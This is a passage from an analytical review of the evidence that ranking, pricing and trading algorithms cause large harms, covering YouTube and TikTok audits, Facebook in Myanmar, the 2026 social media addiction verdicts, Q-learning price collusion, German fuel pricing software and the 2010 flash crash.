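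In the simulation, a type of content is amplified if people consume more of it than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. By that standard, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme items on average. The effect does not depend on the items being extreme, and the researchers say it could equally apply to videos about Japanese carpentry.

A related result suggests the mechanism isn't specific to this model. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared algorithms on two sets of items with content warnings, such as for gore. Personalised recommenders amplified the sensitive items least, while recommending popular or random items amplified them most.

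Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their simulation something like an existence proof, because it shows that a simple model can reconcile the two kinds of evidence, not that YouTube works this way. The simulated users also have fixed preferences, so the simulation can explain why people decline extreme suggestions but can't test whether accepting a few would change what they want.

### Newer audits of TikTok and X

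Researchers have recently tried to make audit bots choose more like people. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account had an assigned interest, and most had a stance on it. A large language model judged from each video's transcript and description whether it suited the account. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it.

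Across more than 80,000 videos, TikTok personalised recommendations more strongly for cooking than for vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and it tended to move accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral material. In contrast, accounts interested in US politics received plenty of videos on the subject, which gradually shifted towards opposing right-wing politics. Overall, TikTok tended to recommend videos that agreed with an account's stance.

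The drift to the left reverses what *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found about a year earlier. The researchers in that audit tried to rule out that Republican videos were simply more popular. They measured likes per recommendation as well as total likes, because a video gets more likes when the algorithm shows it to more people. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may explain the new direction. If so, the algorithm may be recommending whatever political content is drawing attention. But the audits used different methods, which could partly explain the reversal.

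Results also depend on how the bots show their interests. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), bots interested in gaming or food quickly received much more of it. But in a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos did not make an account's feed meaningfully political, so the researchers had to add active searching. This fits the view that TikTok responds to demand for politics more than it creates it. *PersonaAct* (2026) used agents with detailed personas on the Chinese apps Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou, and tested whether reversing their tastes would let them escape an established pattern of recommendations. How easily they escaped varied with the platform and the persona. On Bilibili, the range of recommended topics narrowed as the agents kept watching.

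Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X during the 2024 election. Pecher and colleagues report that new accounts received more right-leaning posts, while accounts with an established leaning mostly received posts from their own side. A new account has not yet shown any preferences, so its feed reflects the platform's defaults and the posts available.

### Where the demand came from

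The demand-side explanation is that extreme channels thrive because some people want them and platforms make them easy to find. It accounts well for how viewers have reached these channels on YouTube since 2019. Most already subscribe, many come from other websites, and their attitudes in 2018 predict their viewing in 2020.

However, YouTube may have helped to form those attitudes. It had been running for 13 years by the 2018 survey, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have introduced some participants to such channels and increased their resentment. An old recommendation can also keep having an effect through subscriptions, as happened with followed accounts in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

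YouTube's own figures give the reply some support. The company said its 2019 changes halved watch time from recommendations of borderline content. If that is right, recommendations had previously produced a good deal of this viewing, although some viewers may have found the same videos by searching. Simulations also show that a feedback loop can narrow users' tastes, as measured by their behaviour. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), what each user consumed became steadily less varied under every recommender tested.

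Demand can also come from the people who make the videos. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause. They compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 who had not. The videos the first group watched contained 13 per cent more grievance language and 7 per cent more anger. Changes in what channels produced tended to come before changes in what audiences watched, but for anger in the first group's channels, changes in viewing also tended to come before changes in production.

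The sample is small, and its labels are noisy. Each person answered about two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved further towards extremism. Random variation alone would make the larger of the two changes positive on average, so some of the 52 may not have changed at all. Their exposure to anger and grievance also fell over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a recommender steadily showing them more of it.

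So the demand-side explanation is better supported for recent YouTube. The reply remains plausible for the years before 2019, and nobody outside the company has a record of personalised recommendations from that period. Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't establish Russell's version of events, because a recommender that only predicted the next click could have introduced users to the same material. To find out where users' tastes came from, researchers would have to survey people before they first used a platform, then record every recommendation they saw and which ones they followed.

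## Case reports: large harms attributed to ranking systems

Most of the field experiments found small shifts in attitude, and recent audits found few people whom YouTube had led to extremist channels. Critics of ranking systems often have much larger harms in mind, such as the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The evidence on harms of that size comes from case reports, in which investigators reconstruct an event or a person's history from documents and testimony.

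A case report can cover harms that nobody could produce in an experiment, and it can trace the steps from a post to a riot. But each event happened only once, under the ranking the platform used at the time, so investigators can't observe what would have happened under a different ranking.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), they killed thousands of people, burned down hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Most internet users in Myanmar went online through Facebook, where posts described the Rohingya as dogs, terrorists and invaders.

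The first of three investigations into Facebook's part in this was a United Nations fact-finding mission. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role", as Time reported. The mission was more cautious in its report to the UN Human Rights Council that September. It called the role of social media significant and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate, but asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real violence. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later told Amnesty that they had had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Their conclusion is therefore about Facebook as a means of communication, regardless of how it ranked posts.

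Facebook paid for the second investigation, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), by the non-profit organisation BSR, which kept editorial control. BSR consulted about 60 people and stressed that its work was not an audit. It described a minority of users exploiting the platform in a country with deep-rooted discrimination, and wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It also recommended that Facebook research how hate speech spreads in Myanmar, which suggests that the company did not yet have a good answer. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised BSR for avoiding difficult questions that the UN mission had raised. When Facebook published the assessment, it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

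Amnesty carried out the third investigation, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. Amnesty concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted incitement and that the company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty was judging responsibility under human rights standards and didn't estimate how much less violence would have occurred with a different feed.

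### Amplification, and the people who used it

The most specific evidence of amplification in Amnesty's report dates from 2020. Facebook staff looked into a video by U Wirathu, a monk and prominent anti-Rohingya agitator whom the company had banned two years earlier. Over 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends.

The same internal document attributes 53 per cent of all video time in Myanmar to chaining (another passage gives 40 per cent), so an ordinary video would also have found much of its audience this way. The comparison is rough because one figure counts views and the other time. The Wirathu video's figure shows that Facebook was playing it to people who had not chosen it, but only the excess over an ordinary video suggests that the algorithm favoured him. The episode also took place three years after the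 atrocities.

An internal Facebook presentation from 2016 attributed 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups to the company's recommendation tools. This figure alone does not show whether the tools favoured extremist groups, because the share for other groups, such as gardening groups and football clubs, might be just as high.

In July 2014, before the atrocities, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Facebook then supported a local campaign against hate speech by releasing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for people to post in response to hateful content. Activists noticed that posts with stickers seemed to become more popular, and concluded that the algorithm was counting each sticker as engagement. They were judging from outside, but a system that counts responses without interpreting them would behave this way. In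 this case, contrary to Russell's expectation, more knowledge of people would have made the system less harmful.

The people who wrote the posts did understand their audience. Amnesty cites a *New York Times* investigation that found hundreds of military personnel had set up fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, then filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar, found that the army and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist group, employed hundreds of full-time staff between them. Their pages used clickbait headlines, asked for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts in a single post.

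Some of the harmful content on Facebook in Myanmar did not depend on ranking to reach people. By the end of 2017, the official Facebook page of the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had over 1.3 million followers, who could have received his posts in a chronological feed. Private messages also caused harm. In September 2017, one chain message warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims, and another warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Mobs then attacked Muslim houses, shops and a mosque in two towns. Activists later complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that messages of this kind were spreading through Facebook Messenger, where users rather than a ranking system pass messages on.

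Facebook also left up posts that it could have removed. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. According to one investigation, it still had only five in April 2018, for 18 million users. The UN mission reported one post four times because it named a human rights defender as a traitor and had drawn comments calling for his death. Each time, Facebook answered that the post broke no rule. Facebook could have deleted the post without changing the ranking, but it would have needed a reviewer who could read it.

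The hatred also predated the platform. The UN mission traced the Rohingya's exclusion from the nation back to the 1960s and described decades of state-sponsored stigma. It held the army chiefly responsible for the crimes and found that a single command controlled the forces that committed them.

Amnesty's report mentions research on the Rwandan genocide of 1994, during which the radio station RTLM broadcast propaganda against the Tutsi minority. One study estimated that killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that received RTLM's signal than in villages that did not. A transmitter sends everyone the same programme and does not adjust it to their responses, so propaganda can add to mass violence without a ranking algorithm. A similar comparison could provide better evidence about Facebook's ranking, but it would need comparable places in Myanmar where the feed worked differently.

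How much harm can be attributed to the ranking system also depends on what would have replaced it. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, which would have helped an army with hundreds of staff posting at peak hours. Turning off chained videos might have reduced the spread of Wirathu's video more reliably, but we still would not know how many of his viewers would have looked for it themselves.

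The case is therefore strong evidence that Facebook helped people spread hatred before and during a mass atrocity, and weaker evidence that its ranking made the hatred spread further. It is not enough to calculate how much of the violence the ranking caused.

### Points for comments and reactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would give priority to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. In practice, it gave more weight to responses that take some effort. The *Wall Street Journal* described the scheme in September 2021, using documents from Haugen. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth five, a share without added text was also worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook also adjusted the scores according to how the people involved were connected.

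Suppose a political party publishes two posts, one about a new clinic and one attacking a rival. The table shows each post's score, first with every response counting as one point and then with the 2018 weights.

| Post | Likes | Reactions | Long comments | Score, equal weights | Score, 2018 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clinic | 100 | 10 | 2 | 112 | 210 |
| Attack on rival | 20 | 20 | 12 | 52 | 480 |

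The clinic post scores more than twice as high as the attack post with equal weights, but less than half as high with the 2018 weights. If likes and reactions keep their 2018 values, the attack post scores higher whenever a long comment is worth more than three points. The result would be the same if all 12 commenters were objecting to the attack.

Facebook's staff knew about this problem. In an internal post from December 2019, which Amnesty quotes, an employee wrote that a comment saying "you hate a thing" could count as a positive signal for a post and spread it much more widely. People "game this" by posting ever more outrageous things. The employee explained that the ranking system predicted both what a user would respond to and what the user would pass on for others to respond to. Outrage and misinformation were more likely to spread by being passed on, the employee wrote, and removing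 the predictions about passing things on had improved the company's measures of misinformation and hate in recent experiments.

This last point is better evidence than most of the material in the documents because it compares two versions of the ranking. But it concerns what people saw, and the quoted passages include no figures or information about effects on attitudes or violence. The documents also include many opinions from employees who were arguing for changes. These employees had data that outsiders lacked, but they were taking one side of an internal dispute.

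Another internal document says that staff could predict, with moderate accuracy, whether a proposed ranking change would increase hate speech, but could not reliably find and demote the individual posts responsible. Facebook's ranking program was therefore not using information that the company had about the harm. According to Amnesty's report, the document's author complained that "policy concerns" often prevented technical fixes even when they were possible.

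The *Wall Street Journal* also reported what Facebook's researchers had heard from political parties in Europe. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

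The reply doesn't contradict the party's account, since a country can be divided for old reasons and its politicians can still become more negative because a platform rewards it. But the account is the team's own estimate, not a count of posts, and a party has an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for its attacks on opponents. Still, it is direct testimony from people who changed what they wrote and gave the ranking as their reason. The field experiments changed too few feeds to detect such an effect.

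### Publishers who learn what the feed rewards

The party's staff already knew what makes Polish voters angry, so Facebook's ranking system did not need to model this. The staff wrote posts, watched how the feed's audience responded and how the posts scored, and wrote more of whatever did well.

In Myanmar, some of the people who adapted wanted only money. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles there, a programme that let publishers put articles directly on Facebook and paid them according to clicks and views. Amnesty cites an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, which drew on Rio's research and found that six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook in 2015 were legitimate news media. By 2017 only two were, and by 2018 none. The rest were clickbait and fake news sites, and a successful one could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average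 salary.

Rio told Amnesty that many of these sites spread stories about the Rohingya, for example that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. Their owners were not necessarily hostile to Muslims, and some supported the governing party rather than the army. The number of people online and the political situation were also changing, so the before-and-after figures can't show that Instant Articles caused the whole change. But the payments gave the owners a clear motive, and the timing is consistent with Instant Articles having contributed.

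Adaptation of this kind can spread widely without anyone understanding why a story works. In a hypothetical group of 100 publishers, five print inflammatory stories and get 150 clicks a week each, while the other 95 get 100 each. Every week, the ten publishers with the fewest clicks each copy a different one of the ten with the most. After one week there are ten inflammatory publishers, because only five of the top ten were inflammatory. From then on the whole top ten is inflammatory, so the number rises by ten a week until all 100 publishers print inflammatory stories after ten weeks. Total clicks have then risen from 10,250 to 15,000 a week, although the ranking system has not changed.

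This is the same process as the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, with publishers in place of the learning programs. The example exaggerates the speed and reach of the process, since readers' attention is limited and some publishers would refuse to join in. It still shows how a fixed ranking rule, with no memory and no long-term objective, could end up surrounded by harmful material that raises its score.

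Copying, however, can only spread stories that already exist. Someone first had to invent the story about weapons in mosques, which required knowing what Buddhists in Myanmar feared. Selecting the story did not require understanding people. An optimiser that only selects can therefore cause harm that depends on detailed knowledge of a society, provided that people with that knowledge are competing for its rewards.

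This differs from the process Russell describes, because the parties try to change voters for their own reasons. The harm doesn't require the ranking system to plan ahead or any voter to become more profitable to Facebook.

Adaptation also affects who can prevent the harm. Facebook removed one skilled user when it banned Min Aung Hlaing in 2018, but others could learn to use the same ranking. Changing the weights would alter the rewards for every user, and users would then adapt to the new weights. To measure how much they adapt, a platform would have to use different weights in several comparable countries, long enough for publishers to notice, and then compare what they wrote.

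### Compulsive use by young people

In other cases, the alleged harm is much closer to what platforms try to increase. A teenager who can't stop scrolling at two in the morning adds directly to engagement, whereas a riot set off by a post is incidental to it. A company could increase compulsive use just by testing a video app with and without autoplay and keeping the version that people used for longer.

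On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, whom the court called Kaley or K.G.M. She said that she had used YouTube and Instagram addictively from a young age, and that this had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew the platforms could harm minors, and had failed to warn users adequately. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

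The Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026) reports that her lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters. They did so because Section 230 of a 1996 US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which would have made it much harder to bring a claim that Instagram had shown her harmful posts.

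The verdict is therefore weak evidence about ranking. Infinite scroll is a fixed feature that works the same way for everyone, like the dispenser in Skinner's box. Whether people keep scrolling also depends on what the recommender shows them next, but the jury did not have to separate the two effects. Its findings about knowledge and warnings concern what the companies' staff knew, not what the software had learned.

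The two sides also disagreed about what caused her illness. The defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by her parents was responsible, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). A non-unanimous jury found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. That finding allows for other causes, even major ones. Jurors had only one person's history and could not compare it with how she would have fared without the apps, or with the same apps but no autoplay.

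The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, repeating that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed within a week of Meta. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, so the harm may be widespread, but the number of lawsuits doesn't measure its extent.

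Ranking plays a larger part in the European Commission's findings under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". The Commission's suggested changes included adapting the recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

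The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram in July. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* lists the features at fault as highly personalised recommendations, infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission also objected that Meta had not considered information about how long minors used the apps at night, and that teenagers could easily dismiss its time limits. It wanted Meta to make its recommender systems depend less on engagement.

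| Case in 2026 | What the jury or regulator faulted | Was ranking at issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury: Meta and YouTube | Negligent design and operation, and failure to warn | Not separately from the rest of the design |
| New Mexico jury: Meta | Breaches of state law on child exploitation; $375 million penalty | The state's case was about features that helped predators |
| European Commission: TikTok (preliminary) | Addictive design, and inadequate assessment and reduction of risks | Yes, as one feature among several |
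| European Commission: Meta (preliminary) | Addictive design, and inadequate assessment and reduction of risks | Yes, as one feature among several |

The Commission examined whether the companies had properly assessed and reduced a risk. It did not need to establish how many young people the recommenders had harmed, or how much less they would have used the apps if the ranking had been different. If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine the companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

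The European Commission's proceedings against Meta also include a separate inquiry that is closer to Russell's argument. According to Digi24's *Comisia Europeană acuză Meta că Facebook și Instagram creează dependență*, the Commission is examining whether the recommendation algorithms of Facebook and Instagram produce "rabbit hole" effects. That inquiry would have to consider what the algorithms show people, not only how hard the apps make it to stop using them.

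## Pricing and trading algorithms: harm without an audience to persuade

If a program sets the price of petrol higher than competition would have, drivers lose money whatever their opinions. Markets therefore offer a simpler test than feeds of whether an optimiser can do large harm without understanding people, since much of the dispute about feeds concerns whether people's views changed and whether the change was bad for them.

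### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms each let a Q-learning program set their price. Q-learning is the table-based method that learned to change its users in the simulated news feeds. In every period, the two programs each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A standard formula determines how much each firm sells at those prices, and each program receives its firm's profit. The only other information a program has is the pair of prices from the previous period. It has no description of the customers or the formula, and it can't communicate with the other program.

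Each program's table has 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices it can charge after each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices. An entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price after that pair, with a discount factor of 0.95. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning method and treated a session as finished when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

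They compared the results with two benchmarks. In the competitive outcome, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. In the monopoly outcome, the prices maximise the firms' combined profit. If each item costs 1 to produce, the competitive price works out at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.92. The measure of success is the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ)

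where π is a firm's average profit, πₙ its profit under competition and πₘ its profit under monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the firms do as well as a monopolist.

The programs achieved a gain of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the version that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely, the gain was 85 per cent, which by their formula means about 44 per cent more profit than under competition. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, about 21 per cent above the competitive price.

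At that price either firm could earn more immediately by undercutting the other. To find out why the programs didn't, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In the next period the other program cut its own price from 1.78 by about 13 per cent, a response nobody had programmed. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that had undercut lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

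The profit gain also depended on the programs' ability to look ahead.

| Variation | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two firms, discount factor 0.35 | 16% |

The last figure is close to the competitive result, because the programs could not choose the exact competitive price, and the nearest price above it would give a gain of about 12 per cent. The gain was also small for programs that had no memory of previous prices and so could not respond to undercutting.

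These programs do what Russell's fourth step requires of a recommender. They give up profit now because doing so affects another party's later behaviour, and they mostly stop when later profit is given little weight. They do this without representing customers. Their tables do contain an implicit model of the market, since the entries reflect how the rival responds to a price cut, but the rival whose behaviour they influence is another program.

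### Strategy or failed learning

In one typical setting, learning took an average of 850,000 periods, or eight years if the firms changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation beforehand. To test how much of this training would carry over, they paired programs that had each learned with a different partner. The profit gain fell to about 20 per cent, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

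Real firms might not use Q-learning to set prices at all. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that it is especially common in pricing, and cites work in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude. A firm could avoid Q-learning's slow start by having a large language model set its prices, but this would be a poor test of whether a system that knows nothing about people can cause harm, since such a model has already been trained on text about cartels and price wars.

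A deeper objection is that the programs may be charging high prices by mistake. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. Programs can also charge high prices because they have failed to learn that undercutting pays. The made-up profits below, for a firm that can charge a high or a low price, show how this can happen.

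| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Firm charges low | 14 | 6 |

The low price earns a firm 4 more whatever its rival does. But suppose each firm uses a bandit algorithm that records only the average profit from each price. If the two algorithms happen to change their prices together, each records about 10 for the high price and 6 for the low one, and both settle on the high price. In general, an algorithm records a higher average profit for the high price if the rival's chance of charging the low price is more than 50 percentage points higher when the firm charges the low price than when it charges the high one. The same kind of misleading correlation kept Krueger's myopic learner cooperating with itself. Neither algorithm punishes the other for cutting its price, and neither has the memory to do so.

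Real learning programs can fall into this trap. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes work by Hansen and colleagues in which bandit algorithms reached high prices, and work by Banchio and Mantegazza that traces such prices to correlated errors in what the programs have learned. *Online Optimization Algorithms* reports that in a simple game, algorithms that never randomise always learned to cooperate, while randomising ones never did. Identical algorithms that never randomise would keep making the same choices as each other, as in the example. Prices fall to the competitive level, at least for myopic programs, if a program works out after each period what its other prices would have earned. In the example, the calculation would show that it could have earned 14 instead of 10.

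Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In about half of the sessions in their main experiment, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's, and on average the programs' profits were only 0.2 per cent below what the best response would have earned. In later work they distinguished "genuine" collusion from "spurious" high prices, and classed their original result as genuine because of how the programs responded to undercutting and the effect of the discount factor. They classed high prices as spurious when they arose because the programs began with exaggerated estimates of every price's value.

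Researchers still disagree about whether the price cuts work as punishment, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* argues that they don't. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how Q-learning firms lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, including a minimum probability that this will happen. Only some of the pricing patterns it analyses involve punishment and reward. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) also argues that high prices don't require threats.

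The difference matters for Russell's argument because genuine collusion would be a learned long-horizon strategy, whereas spurious collusion is accidental harm from a program that optimises poorly. Customers pay the same either way. Calvano and colleagues argue that mistaken high prices shouldn't last, because firms would soon discard a program that failed badly to maximise profit. But a firm has little reason to look for a fault when its profits have just risen by 40 per cent.

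### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from the prices. They chose several markers of algorithmic pricing and tested each station for a structural break, a date when its behaviour changed abruptly and stayed changed. For example, a station might change its price four times a day for a year, then start changing it ten times a day. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference, although some stations may have changed their habits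 for other reasons.

Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. An owner who expects a good year might invest in software, and margins would then rise even if the software did nothing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which make a station more likely to adopt but are unlikely to be a reaction to conditions near that station. If margins rise at stations whose brands have adopted, the software is a more plausible cause.

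The working-paper version by Assad and her co-authors gives these estimates.

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or more stations, on average | Up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins did not rise at stations that had the software but no competitor, and in markets with two stations they rose only when both had it. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins by predicting better what drivers would pay, stations without a competitor should have gained too. On a hypothetical margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase adds €1.40 to the price of a 50-litre tank, which few drivers would notice. Over a million such purchases, drivers would pay €1.4 million more.

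The study cannot establish how the software did this, because the researchers saw only prices, not the programs. The software may have learned to punish undercutting, or it may have followed a rule that someone wrote, such as matching any price cut at once. It may also have used detailed predictions of demand. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software supplier's customers coordinate through it. In that case, people at the supplier would hold some of the knowledge behind the high prices. The researchers had no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand had behaved anticompetitively. The study is good evidence that automated pricing can cost drivers money, but it provides little evidence about how much a program needs to know to do so.

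### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known accident in automated trading involved an even simpler kind of program. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 in four minutes, and that one trade in Apple was made at almost $100,000 a share.

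*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the fall to a large sale in an already nervous market. At 2.32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect its investments against a fall in share prices. According to the report, it used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, without regard to price or time.

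The rule is sensible because heavy trading usually means that many buyers are available, but that was not true this time. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and are designed to keep their holdings small. The programs soon resold the contracts, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster.

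A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. If B is the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, and high-frequency traders resell each of its contracts k times, total volume settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

With B at 10,000 contracts and no resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If traders resell each contract five times, it sells about 1,960. At 11 resales the formula has no solution, because each minute's selling adds enough volume to make the program sell faster in the next.

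No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared the behaviour of the most active high-frequency traders that day with their behaviour over the previous three days, and found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell.

### How much the selling program explains

CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, denied that the sale was disruptive. Its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) points out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. The program made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes a similar defence from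 Waddell & Reed, which added that it believed it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract during the fall.

The timing is a problem for the regulators' account, but CME Group's 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because it counts all sales, whether or not they put lasting pressure on the price. Suppose that 90 of every 100 contracts sold pass between high-frequency traders whose holdings end up unchanged. Only the other 10 put lasting pressure on the price, so if the program sold 5 of those, it supplied half the pressure.

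Other researchers have looked for causes besides the size of the sale. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) found that prices fell further than its model predicts for a sale of this size, which suggests that the speed of selling made the fall worse. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers evidence that the traders who normally keep prices in line between markets stopped doing so, leaving the seller dependent on the buyers in one market.

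The US government later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, timed to the millisecond, and concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it, because he placed them so far from the current price that they had almost no effect on later prices. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They also warned that nobody can rerun the day, and that analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that were trading.

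However much the selling program contributed to the crash, it followed a fixed rule, learned nothing and had no score that the crash could raise, so it was not an optimiser. Menkveld and Yueshen note that such an event can be extremely costly for the large seller itself. The crash therefore supports the claim that a program can contribute to large harms without modelling people, but it is not evidence that optimisation leads programs to cause them.

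### Speed, scale, feedback and control

The selling program could contribute to so much damage partly because it acted faster than people could judge what was happening. At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason: reports of share trades had been arriving later and later during the fall, and the recovery coincided with the reporting system starting to label them as late. A short pause or a better label may therefore have been enough to help prices recover, which suggests that speed was a large part of the problem.

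Speed matters much less at a petrol station, where the loss builds up over months. The harm there is large only because the same small overcharge applies to so many purchases.

All three cases involve feedback. Calvano's programs respond to each other's prices, and petrol margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had software. In the crash, the selling program responded to volume that its own sales had helped to create. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up available offers to ordinary investors who trade on what they think a share is worth. A program that is harmless among people may therefore be dangerous among other programs, and testing it alone would not reveal this.

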